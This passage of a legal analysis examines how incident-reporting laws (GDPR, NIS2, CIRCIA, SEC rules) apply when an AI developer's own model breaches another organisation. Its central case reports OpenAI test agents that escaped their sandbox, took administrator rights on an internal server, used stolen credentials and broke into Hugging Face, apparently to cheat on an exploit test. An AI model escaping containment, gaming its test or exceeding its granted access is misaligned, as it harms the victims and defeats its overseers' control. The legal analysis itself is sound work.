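# Cyber incident reporting when an AI developer's own model causes the breach

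## How cyber incident reporting works, and the breach that tests it

Cyber incident reporting laws require organisations to tell someone, usually a public authority, when an intruder gets into their computer systems or an accident exposes the data they hold. Legislatures have passed these laws since the early 2000s, one sector or one kind of harm at a time, so a single break-in can fall under several of them. Authorities use the reports to warn other likely targets, to help with the response and to check whether the organisation had looked after its systems properly.

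In several cases in 2026, the intruder was an AI model that its own developer was testing or training. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes such "breakouts" at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and concludes that no US federal law clearly requires the companies to report them. Here, a *developer-caused breach* means unauthorised access to another organisation's systems by an AI model that its own developer, or a contractor testing for the developer, was running. The *victim* is the organisation whose systems the model entered, not the people whose data that organisation holds.

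What the developer must report, and to whom, depends on how each law defines the duty. The laws have nearly the same parts, though the details vary widely.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has six parts: a covered entity, a trigger, a threshold, a clock, a recipient and required content. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has all six.

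The *covered entity* is the organisation that the law applies to. Under the GDPR, the duty to notify the authority falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. An organisation that doesn't meet a law's definition of a covered entity has no duties under that law, however bad the breach, so lawyers usually check the definition first.

The *trigger* is the kind of event that the covered entity must report by law. Under the GDPR, it is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The law firm HSF Kramer, in an analysis of the Hugging Face case from July 2026, points out that this definition expressly includes accidents and has never required a human culprit. Whether the intruder is a person or an AI model therefore does not affect whether the event meets the definition.

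The *threshold* is how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. A controller need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, and NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important entities, covers only "significant" incidents. A breach that seems obviously reportable from the headlines may still fall below the threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold.

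The *clock* consists of a time limit and the moment it starts. A GDPR controller has 72 hours, where feasible, from becoming aware of a breach to report it. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of awareness, a fuller notification within 72, and a final report within a month. The starting moment tends to cause more trouble than the time limit. HSF Kramer stresses that under the GDPR the clock starts at awareness, and the organisation may not wait until its investigation is complete. But an organisation can know for weeks that something is wrong before it knows of the specific event that the law requires it to report.

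The *recipient* is the body or person that must receive the report, and a report sent to the wrong one can be wasted. Fischer and Presta recount that when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company told the government by writing to a general public inbox.

The *content* is what the report must contain, which the GDPR lets a controller supply in phases because early facts are often wrong. It usually covers what a victim would know: which systems and data the intruder reached, and what the victim is doing about it. A developer would have other things to report, such as which model was running, which safeguards its staff had switched off for the test, and what the model's logs record. A form designed for victims may have no obvious place for this information.

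### Four kinds of notice

"Reporting" a breach can mean any of four acts. A *regulator report* goes to a public authority and often stays confidential. A *victim notice* is a direct message telling an organisation that someone has accessed its systems. *Notice to individuals* goes to the people whose data the intruder may have reached, so that they can change a password or watch a bank account. *Public disclosure* goes to everyone, through a blog post, a press statement or, for a listed company, a filing that investors can read.

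Doing one of these does not generally discharge a duty to do another. A blog post is no substitute for a filing that a regulator requires, and a confidential filing leaves the victim none the wiser. The right moment for each differs as well. A victim needs word immediately, even if the facts are rough, because the intruder may still be inside or may hold passwords that still work. A public statement at that same moment could point other attackers to a hole that nobody has yet closed. A regulator can take rough facts in confidence and corrections later. (A complaint to the police is something else again. It asks for an investigation, and it does not normally count as the report that a breach law requires.)

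Victim notice fits poorly into this scheme. Drafters who assumed that victims would discover breaches themselves would have little reason to require anyone else to notify them. But when a developer causes the breach, its message to the victim may be the most useful of the four for the victim.

### Why the duty falls on the victim

That assumption follows from the kind of intruder the drafters had in mind. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network to extort a ransom will not report it, and a law requiring him to do so would only add a minor offence to a serious one. Legislatures therefore put the duty on the victim organisation, which authorities could find and fine. The victim also had its own system logs and its customers' contact details. Regulators had a further interest in the victim because its own security might have been poor. HSF Kramer says the victim will face scrutiny of its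 safeguards "whoever, or whatever, the attacker was".

An AI developer is a very different intruder from an extortion gang. It has an address, a legal department and a security team, and it holds records of what its model did. It did not want the break-in, and once it finds out, it has some reasons to disclose it and some to keep quiet. For instance, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model when news of another hacked account came out in late July. A duty to report could change how a company in that position behaves, which it could never do with an extortion gang.

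Criminal law does not clearly treat the developer as the criminal, either. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got out of control. Such charges would be difficult because, as Fischer and Presta note, the statute requires proof that the attacker accessed a computer intentionally. HSF Kramer finds much the same problem in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, where nobody has yet tested how knowledge and intent apply to the operator of an autonomous agent. Fischer and Presta also write that for the most part the companies "bear no responsibility", which looks too strong. HSF Kramer expects civil claims for losses to raise fewer conceptual problems, since a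 court can apply the familiar tests of duty, breach and causation to whoever deployed the agent.

A few newer laws require AI developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office, and California, New York and Illinois have also passed reporting laws. These laws place the duty on the right company, but their definitions mostly concern deaths, injuries and other large harms. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' threshold for reporting. Breach laws do cover break-ins, but they require the victim to report them rather than the developer.

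### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where AI researchers publish and download models and datasets. Its systems were the target in the best-documented breach so far caused by an AI developer's own model. Hugging Face and the developer both published detailed accounts, which agree on the main dates, though press reports and summaries sometimes differ from them by a day or two. Exact times below are in UTC.

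The incident began at OpenAI, which trains and tests its models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, inside "sandboxes" meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, on 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking for it on a shared internal server. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. On 26 May, agents with internet access found six login tokens that belonged to Hugging Face users and were exposed online, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around this time, an internal team noticed activity on the message board and some of the disallowed internet access.

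OpenAI reports no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion. Still, in May an agent wrote to Hugging Face's platform with somebody else's token, which arguably meets the definition of a developer-caused breach, though a nearly harmless one. This happened more than six weeks before the breach that made the news.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the internal server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The on-call staff advised that the test run could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down.

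Some accounts date OpenAI's response to 4 July as well. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the outage, the revoked credentials and the patch under that day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) has the patch in place by 6 July. The technical report dates the steps separately. The outage came late on 4 July and the alert on 5 July. Responders had opened a security incident by 19:50 that evening, and a rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. That day OpenAI also told JFrog, the vendor of the server software, about the flaw that the agents had used. This was a vulnerability disclosure, which reports a defect in a product, and not one of the four kinds of notice. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

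OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken over one of its own servers, but it had not worked out the rest. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen it in May. Many reporting deadlines depend on when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, but that awareness can evidently be spread over several teams and several weeks.

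By 8 July agents had regained access to the internet. On 9 July they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing service, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. From 11 to 13 July they compromised Hugging Face's own production systems. These dates come from OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, relaying a Reuters report, attributes the same dates to Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf. The 9 July starting date given elsewhere comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, whose summary Schneier reproduces. Its reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July because it covers the whole campaign of some 17,600 recovered actions, including the two days the agents spent on other companies'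 infrastructure before they got into Hugging Face.

The agents abused the part of the platform that processes uploaded datasets, collected passwords and keys there, and spread to other internal systems. Both companies think the agents were trying to cheat on the test, having inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. According to OpenAI's report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from access to one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The effect on customers was small by comparison. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests, and that the only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. The breach therefore looks minor under a law that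 measures seriousness by personal data, but grave under one that measures it by control over systems.

Hugging Face most likely detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July. The date matters because a victim's reporting deadline usually runs from about the time of detection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its public notice of Thursday 16 July, says only "earlier this week". The last action the company recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a technology firm's summary of the company's later report, adds that the security team had cut network access by then. The detection date therefore rests partly on a second-hand account.

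The notice of 16 July described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (the FBI, according to Tom's Hardware). It was still assessing whether customer or partner data had been affected, and promised to contact any affected parties directly.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. (This date is from the technical report; Willison gives 16 July.) At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the same internal server software, and that afternoon responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. They did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account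 on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them in its own clean-up, and that its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Attribution, the work of establishing who or what carried out an intrusion, thus took evidence from both companies, which helps explain why some statements about the discovery seem to conflict. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public disclosure of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the alert on its own systems. The exchange of 20 July revealed that the same agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI's discovery on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which fits the alert but is too early for the link to Hugging Face.

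OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. By then the intrusion had been over for a week. The public had known of the breach for four days before OpenAI knew it was the cause. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged that disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

OpenAI revised its first public account of the breach on 28 July. It had attributed the breach partly to a "pre-release model", and it now clarified that this was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. The update added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more accounts during other evaluations. The company said it would keep notifying the owners of those services directly. The same day, Modal's chief technology officer confirmed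 to Axios that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of Modal's customers. If a rule had allowed only one report, filed early, that report would have described the wrong kind of model and left out most of the other accounts.

### Two incidents and four parties

HSF Kramer calls the case "one story in two acts", the first inside OpenAI and the second at Hugging Face. When applying reporting law, it is safer to treat them as two incidents, because they happened to different organisations, which learned of them at different times.

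| | Incident on OpenAI's systems | Incident on Hugging Face's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that suffered it | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Period | From 26 June (administrator access), with a pause after the rebuild of 5–6 July, to 19 July | 11 to 13 July |
| When that organisation noticed | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Probably 13 July |
| When OpenAI connected it to its own agents | 27 June | 20 July |
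| What the agents reached | Internal servers and stored secrets; no customer data, according to OpenAI | Credentials, source code, five customer datasets, search-query metadata |

A law that places the reporting duty on the organisation whose systems were breached can apply to OpenAI for the left-hand column and to Hugging Face for the right-hand one. It requires nothing of OpenAI for the right-hand column, where OpenAI caused the harm.

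Keeping the columns apart also prevents mistakes about time. OpenAI's delay in telling Hugging Face is correctly measured from 20 July, because the breach of Hugging Face's production systems had not begun by 5 July. But that measure leaves out the fortnight in which OpenAI had restarted the tests despite knowing that its agents had seized an internal server. Whether any law required a report about those events is a separate question, which depends more on AI safety laws than on breach laws.

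The first incident was still going on six days after the second had ended, so the two did not follow one another as neatly as HSF Kramer's image of two acts suggests. HSF Kramer was writing on 23 July, from the companies' first statements. In its August report, OpenAI treats some of the agents' activity on its own infrastructure, including the activity that set off the alert of 19 July, as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. A company could report completely and truthfully on one incident without mentioning the other.

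Such a case can involve four parties: the developer, a contractor that tests its model, the victim, and the victim's customers. The Hugging Face case had no testing contractor. OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure, and ExploitGym's maintainers took no part in running it. When a contractor runs the test, as an outside lab did when Google's Gemini hacked three companies, the developer may not hold the logs or be the first to notice the breach.

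The other two roles can be hard to tell apart. Modal has said that its platform was not compromised; the agents broke into an application that belonged to one of its customers. That customer is the victim there, and a message sent to Modal reaches the customer only if Modal forwards it. Hugging Face's users are customers in the ordinary sense, but some had left working credentials where anyone could find them, and the agents used those credentials to get in. Those users have an obvious interest in being told. Hugging Face is best placed to tell them because it runs their accounts, but it may need the developer to identify which credentials the agents used.

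## Deciding whether the US critical infrastructure rules (CIRCIA) apply

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 so that the federal government would learn quickly of serious cyber incidents in the sectors the country depends on. More than four years later, the law still doesn't require private companies to report anything, because Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

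CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule. It then missed a target of May 2026, as Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, and another of September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still pending there on 10 November. The review can take up to 90 days, which would be until the end of December, as the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) note in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. The text under review is not public.

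For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Everyone else may report voluntarily, and on 9 November CISA released a more detailed online form for doing so. An AI developer whose model has broken into another company's systems may use the form, but CIRCIA does not require the developer to report.

Anyone deciding today whether CIRCIA will apply has to work from the statute and the 2024 proposed rule. Applying them to the 2026 breaches shows what the law would have required if the proposed rule had been in force.

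### Is the developer a covered entity?

Under the statute, a covered entity must belong to one of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors listed in a presidential directive and meet criteria that CISA sets by rule. Information technology is one of the sectors, and CISA reads all of them broadly. *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), which contains CISA's proposed rule and its commentary, states that the overwhelming majority of organisations belong to at least one sector. It gives law firms, advertising firms and think tanks as examples of organisations that generally don't. A company that sells AI models as software and online services would struggle to argue that it is outside the IT sector.

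Under the criteria in CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), a company in one of these sectors qualifies by size if it exceeds the federal small-business standard for its industry, which counts either staff or revenue. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plainly do. A company of any size also qualifies if it meets a criterion written for a particular sector, and there are four for information technology:

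- It knowingly provides IT products or services to the federal government, or supports them.
- It develops and still sells, licenses or maintains "critical software", such as software that runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data.
- It makes, sells or integrates components for industrial control systems and similar technology.
- It performs functions related to internet domain names.

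None of these criteria mentions AI, but a developer that sells its models to a federal agency meets the first. It would have to report every covered incident it suffers, including those that affect no federal customer. The second criterion may cover a developer whose agents operate customers' computers with high privileges. An unreleased research model would not count under it, because the definition CISA borrowed leaves out software used solely for research or testing. This exclusion makes little difference in practice, because once a company is a covered entity for any reason, the reporting duty extends to all of its systems.

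Most large US developers would therefore be covered entities, probably on more than one ground. A contractor that tests models for them might not be covered. A lab with a few dozen staff could fall below the size standard and have no federal customers. Fein and colleagues point out that CISA has also not settled whether the rule would apply to organisations or infrastructure outside the United States.

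### Whose systems have to be affected?

A covered entity has to report a "covered cyber incident", which the statute defines as a substantial cyber incident "experienced by a covered entity". For AI developers, whether the rules apply depends mostly on the word "experienced". A fact sheet from CISA (2024) uses the same word. In a briefing for Congress, *CIRCIA: Notice of Proposed Rule Making*, Jaikaran (2024) describes the proposed rule as requiring businesses to report when they are "victims of cyberattacks".

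A cyber incident, in the proposed rule, is an event that actually jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". It becomes substantial if it leads to any one of four impacts:

| Impact | How serious it must be | Example based on CISA's commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a covered entity's system or network | "Substantial" | An outsider has persistent access, or briefly reaches privileged credentials |
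| Harm to the safety and resiliency of a covered entity's operations | "Serious" | The risk of a hazardous chemical release rises noticeably |
| Disruption of a covered entity's business, or of its delivery of goods or services | No adjective in the text, but CISA would ignore minor disruptions | Customers cannot reach their accounts for an extended period |
| Unauthorised access to a covered entity's systems through a compromised cloud, managed-service or data-hosting provider, or through the supply chain | Any | An intruder gets in with credentials taken from the company that manages the entity's IT |

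All four impacts fall on a covered entity, and only the entity that experiences the incident has to report it, even though a very literal reading of the table might seem to include a developer that is itself a covered entity and whose model harms another one's systems. CISA applies this rule strictly in a closely related case. When an intruder gets into a cloud provider and harms the provider's customers, CISA says the duty to report rests "solely on the covered entity that the incident impacts at a threshold level". The provider reports only if it is itself a covered entity and itself suffers one of the impacts. If a provider whose service let the intruder in doesn't have to report its customers' losses, it is hard to see how the same words could require a report from a developer whose model was the intruder.

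CISA allows for one indirect route to a reportable incident. If a provider lost so much business because of the harm to its customers that its own operations were substantially disrupted, it would have an incident of its own to report. This could happen to a developer if a breach forced it to take its products offline, but stopping a test run, as OpenAI did in July, would not be enough.

It hardly matters who or what the intruder was, or how it got in. The first three impacts count "regardless of cause", so intrusions by AI agents and by people are equally reportable. Congress told CISA to consider how novel or sophisticated an attacker's tactics were, but the agency decided that this should not affect whether an incident is substantial. The impact must also have actually happened, so nobody would have to tell CISA if an agent escaped its sandbox and probed a hospital's firewall without getting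 through.

A covered entity must report a covered incident to CISA within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred. It need not be certain of the cause, because a reasonable belief that someone may have acted without lawful authority is enough. It must then promptly report substantial new information until it has told CISA that the incident is over. A separate 24-hour deadline applies when a covered entity pays a ransom. An AI developer's test would trigger that deadline only if its model demanded money and the victim paid, and the victim would file the report.

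### The exclusion for good-faith work

The statute excludes an incident that someone causes "in good faith" while carrying out a "specific request" from whoever owns or operates the system. If a bank hires an AI developer to test its payment system's defences by attacking it, and the developer's agent accidentally crashes the system, neither company has to report because the bank asked for the attack. CISA gives a similar example, an authorised penetration test that goes wrong. CISA also applies the exclusion to security researchers who work under a company's published bug bounty programme or disclosure policy, provided the authorisation came before the discovery, so a victim's later approval would not count.

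An unintended breach of a third party looks like the opposite case, since Hugging Face did not ask anyone to break into its servers. However, CISA says the request may come from the owner of the system "at issue", even if a different organisation is harmed. In CISA's example, a cloud provider authorises a test of its own systems, and the test takes down software that its customers rely on. Neither the provider nor the customers have to report.

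A developer's lawyer could argue that OpenAI owned the systems on which it ran the test and authorised the test in good faith, and that what happened at Hugging Face was merely a downstream effect.

The argument is weak. In CISA's example, customers lose a service because the tested system fails, but the test never enters the customers' own systems. OpenAI's agents directly entered systems that belonged to another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had also asked its models to solve exercises, which is hardly a "specific request" to collect someone else's passwords. CISA adds that good-faith research should generally stop once the researcher has demonstrated a vulnerability. The agents took data and moved on to other systems, both of which CISA's template for disclosure policies forbids.

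The exclusion also applies to the event rather than to one party, so if the argument succeeded, Hugging Face would not have to report either, and CISA might never hear of a serious intrusion. Congress can't have intended that. But CISA wrote its example before any developer had caused such a breach. A sentence in the final rule limiting the exclusion to systems whose owner agreed to the test would settle the matter.

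### The two halves of the Hugging Face case

OpenAI's agents held administrator rights on one of the company's internal servers from 26 June, and they reached stored secrets. If an outsider had done this, it would very probably have been a substantial loss of confidentiality. That is less certain when the intruder is the company's own model, because the access has to be "without lawful authority". CISA says in its commentary that an employee who gains unauthorised administrator access through a gap in the employer's controls could cause a reportable incident, if the impact is large enough. An agent that takes administrator rights nobody gave it is in much the same position.

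OpenAI would have a better claim to the good-faith exclusion for this half, since it owned the server and had ordered the test. The obvious objection is that it had authorised attacks on the test's targets, not on the server. The exclusion also seems to assume that one party requests the work and another does it, but OpenAI did both. On balance, it seems OpenAI would have to file a report, though a careful lawyer could advise otherwise.

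When a report would have been due is also arguable. Staff traced the first alert to the test on 27 June and let the run continue, so they evidently did not think they had a serious incident. By 19:50 on 5 July they had opened a security incident. If that was when they first reasonably believed a reportable incident had occurred, the 72 hours ended at 19:50 on 8 July, less than seven hours before the first action that Hugging Face later recovered from the agents' campaign against outside companies. CISA could hardly have prevented anything in that time, but it would have known nearly two weeks before OpenAI's public statement that a developer's agents had seized a server and could leave their sandbox.

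For the second half, the reporting duty would fall on Hugging Face if it is a covered entity. It would qualify if it exceeds the small-business standard or knowingly supplies the federal government. CISA considered adding a criterion for platforms that host open-source code but left it out, partly because it thinks the federal-supplier criterion already covers code repositories whose operators know the government uses them. The impact is easier to judge than coverage, because the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters and took credentials and private code, which fits CISA's description of a substantial loss. Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion on 13 July, so its report would have been due around 16 July, the day it published its notice.

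OpenAI would not have had to report this half to CISA, even after it learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible. But the proposed rule requires a victim to identify whoever it reasonably believes caused the incident, and to update its report when it learns something substantial. Hugging Face would therefore have had to add OpenAI's name promptly after 20 July. What CISA learned about the model, the test and the missing safeguards would have depended on what OpenAI chose to tell Hugging Face.

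Most of the smaller intrusions would not have to be reported. In May an agent used another person's token to create a repository on Hugging Face, which caused no substantial loss. The agents also took over a company's application on Modal's cloud, but that company may well be too small to be covered, as many victims of such tests are likely to be. If the agents had used keys stolen from Hugging Face to enter the systems of a customer that was a covered entity, that customer would have had to report even a trivial intrusion, because it would have come through a compromised hosting provider.

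### A breach at a water utility

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and gets into the network of a water utility that serves a town of 20,000 people. The utility is a covered entity even if it has few employees, because the proposed rule includes every community water system that serves more than 3,300 people.

If the agent changes the settings that control chemical dosing, the utility has to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing this has happened. CISA's examples of substantial incidents include a significantly higher risk of a hazardous release in water purification. If the agent only reads some billing records, whether the utility has to report depends on how many records it read, how sensitive they are and how long the access lasted. If the agent came in through the firm that manages the utility's computers, the utility has to report any unauthorised access.

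The developer is probably a covered entity too, but it does not have to report because it has not experienced the incident. However, it may be the only one who knows about it. A small utility might not notice an agent that was in its systems for one night, and the 72-hour reporting period does not start until the utility reasonably believes that something has happened. Until then, CISA gets no report. Once the developer tells the utility, the 72 hours begin if they had not already. The utility can authorise the developer to file the report on its behalf, which could be sensible when the developer has the logs, but the utility remains responsible for meeting the deadline.

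If the same agent had entered a small utility serving 2,500 people, neither would have to report under the proposal unless another criterion covered the utility.

### The dispute over breadth

Poireault quotes an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, some 72,000 of them defence contractors that already report incidents to the Department of Defense. CISA deliberately defined covered entities broadly because the statute already restricts which incidents it can demand reports on, and it reasoned that a narrow definition would leave it with too few reports to spot trends or warn others. It defends the size criterion with figures from Verizon's annual study of breaches. In the 2023 edition, organisations with more than 1,000 employees accounted for 41% of the incidents where the victim's size was known, although only about 0.1% of US companies with employees are that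 large.

Industry commenters objected to the number of companies covered and to handing over sensitive details of their security, and they predicted that low-impact reports would overwhelm CISA, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley that Mondaq republished. Another complaint was duplication. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility can owe several federal agencies a report on one incident, each with its own deadline. CIRCIA has an exception for companies that send a substantially similar report to another agency. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

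CISA reopened the discussion with a series of town halls, first planned for the spring and held in June 2026. Fein and colleagues report that many speakers wanted the size criterion removed altogether. Others said the definition of an incident would produce too many reports, or that 72 hours was too short for everything CISA wanted to know. On the deadline, CISA replied that companies could send what they had and add to it later. It promised nothing on scope but kept asking speakers for exact wording and objective criteria. Fein and colleagues conclude that the requirements are unlikely to change substantially, but Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), written after the final text had gone to the White House, says it remains unclear how far CISA has changed the proposal. CISA's requests for precise wording could mean that it intended to narrow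 the rule, or that it wanted to show a court that it had listened.

Two of the changes commenters have asked for would make a difference in the cases above. One would drop the size criterion. The other, which CISA rejected in 2024, would require reports only on incidents that affect critical systems.

| Case | 2024 proposal | Without the size criterion | Critical systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seize OpenAI's own server | OpenAI probably reports | Same, if OpenAI meets an IT criterion | Probably no report |
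| Agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face reports, if covered | Hugging Face reports only if it meets an IT criterion, most likely as a federal supplier | Depends on whether its production clusters count as critical |
| Agent alters a water utility's chemical dosing | Utility reports | Utility reports | Utility reports |
| Agent reads the utility's billing records | Utility reports if the loss is substantial | Same | Probably no report |

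The water utility is the most likely to stay covered, because it is covered for what it does and not for its size, although CISA could still raise the threshold of 3,300 people. The report on OpenAI's own server is the least likely to stay required. It already depends on a disputed reading of "lawful authority" and of the good-faith exclusion, and a narrower definition of an incident could remove it. Losing it would matter because it is the only report in the table that a developer would have to make.

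No version of the rule that commenters have requested would require a developer to report a breach of someone else's systems. CISA could not easily add that duty on its own, because the statute itself defines a reportable incident as one "experienced by a covered entity". Bringing intrusions by AI developers' own models under CIRCIA would need an act of Congress.

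## Deciding whether a listed company must tell investors

Reports under CIRCIA would go to CISA in confidence, so shareholders would not see them. Partly for that reason, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote its own rule. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) explained that companies were still under-disclosing breaches despite years of guidance, and that investors needed to hear of them publicly and sooner. Since the end of 2023, listed companies have had to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for news that can't wait until the next regular report.

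A developer whose model breaks into someone else's systems will often not have to report the breach under Item 1.05, even if it severely harms the developer's business. The developer may still have to tell investors in another way.

### Which developers the rule covers

Item 1.05 applies to "registrants", companies that must file regular reports with the SEC, usually because their shares trade on a US exchange. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, were registrants throughout 2026, so they had to consider the rule whenever one of their models got into another organisation's systems.

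Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the company expected trading to begin the next day. The duty to file 8-Ks starts when a registration becomes effective, so Item 1.05 did not apply to the intrusions that Anthropic's models had carried out before 18 November.

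OpenAI is still private. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) cites the BBC's description of Anthropic as the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares to the public. Submitting a confidential draft IPO filing would not bring OpenAI under Item 1.05. Hugging Face is also private, so neither company in the best-documented breach of the year had to file anything.

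Foreign companies with shares listed in the US have a lighter duty. When they disclose information about a material incident to a stock exchange, to their shareholders or in another country, they must give the SEC the same information on Form 6-K.

### The two halves of the definition

The SEC defines a "cybersecurity incident" in Item 106 of Regulation S-K, its rules on what company filings must contain. Under the current text, in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, an incident is an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems". It must also jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information on them.

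Suppose a model running on its developer's servers gains internet access through a configuration mistake and breaks into a hospital's systems. Nobody authorised the break-in, and the model conducted it through the developer's systems, so the first half of the definition is met. But the developer's servers still work as before, and no outsider has read or changed anything on them. The break-in jeopardised only the hospital's systems, so the second half is not met, and the developer has no cybersecurity incident to disclose, however serious the harm to the hospital.

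A listed company has to disclose only the incidents it experiences. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident says "a registrant's" in both halves, which could be read to cover an attack on any listed company that came from another one. But Item 106 defines information systems as resources "owned or used by the registrant", meaning the company doing the reporting. CIRCIA also uses the verb "experiences", so developers fall outside its reporting requirement too.

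| Event | On or through the company's systems? | Company's own systems or information in jeopardy? | Incident for that company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies a developer's unreleased model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer's agent seizes one of the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer's agent breaks into a hospital and harms nothing at the developer | Yes | No | No |
| The same break-in, run from a testing contractor's servers | Only if the developer "uses" those servers | No | No |
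| The same break-in, for a hospital company that is listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026), an article the law firm Foley Hoag published soon after the Hugging Face breach, concludes that it is "not yet clear" when breaches caused by AI would trigger duties to notify, including under SEC rules. For Item 1.05, that conclusion seems too cautious, at least when the developer's own systems are unharmed.

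OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal servers before they attacked anyone else. If OpenAI had been listed, that takeover would have met both halves of the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident. The definition also includes a series of related occurrences, so OpenAI might have had to treat the seizure of the server and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, and to count what it owed Hugging Face as part of the impact. The SEC meant the definition to be read broadly, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Heightens Issuers' Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), which favours treating the two events as one incident. A company that wanted to avoid filing would presumably argue that they were unrelated.

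The word "used" could also cover Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and a platform that stores a company's files is arguably a system the company uses. If the agents had put OpenAI's own files there at risk, OpenAI would have experienced an incident on those servers, but it would have had to consider only the harm to itself.

The second half of the definition is otherwise easy to satisfy. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* points out that the definition depends on whether an event "jeopardizes" the company's systems, and a company can put data in jeopardy without losing any. Many trivial events would qualify, but a company has to disclose an incident only if it is material.

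### When an incident is material

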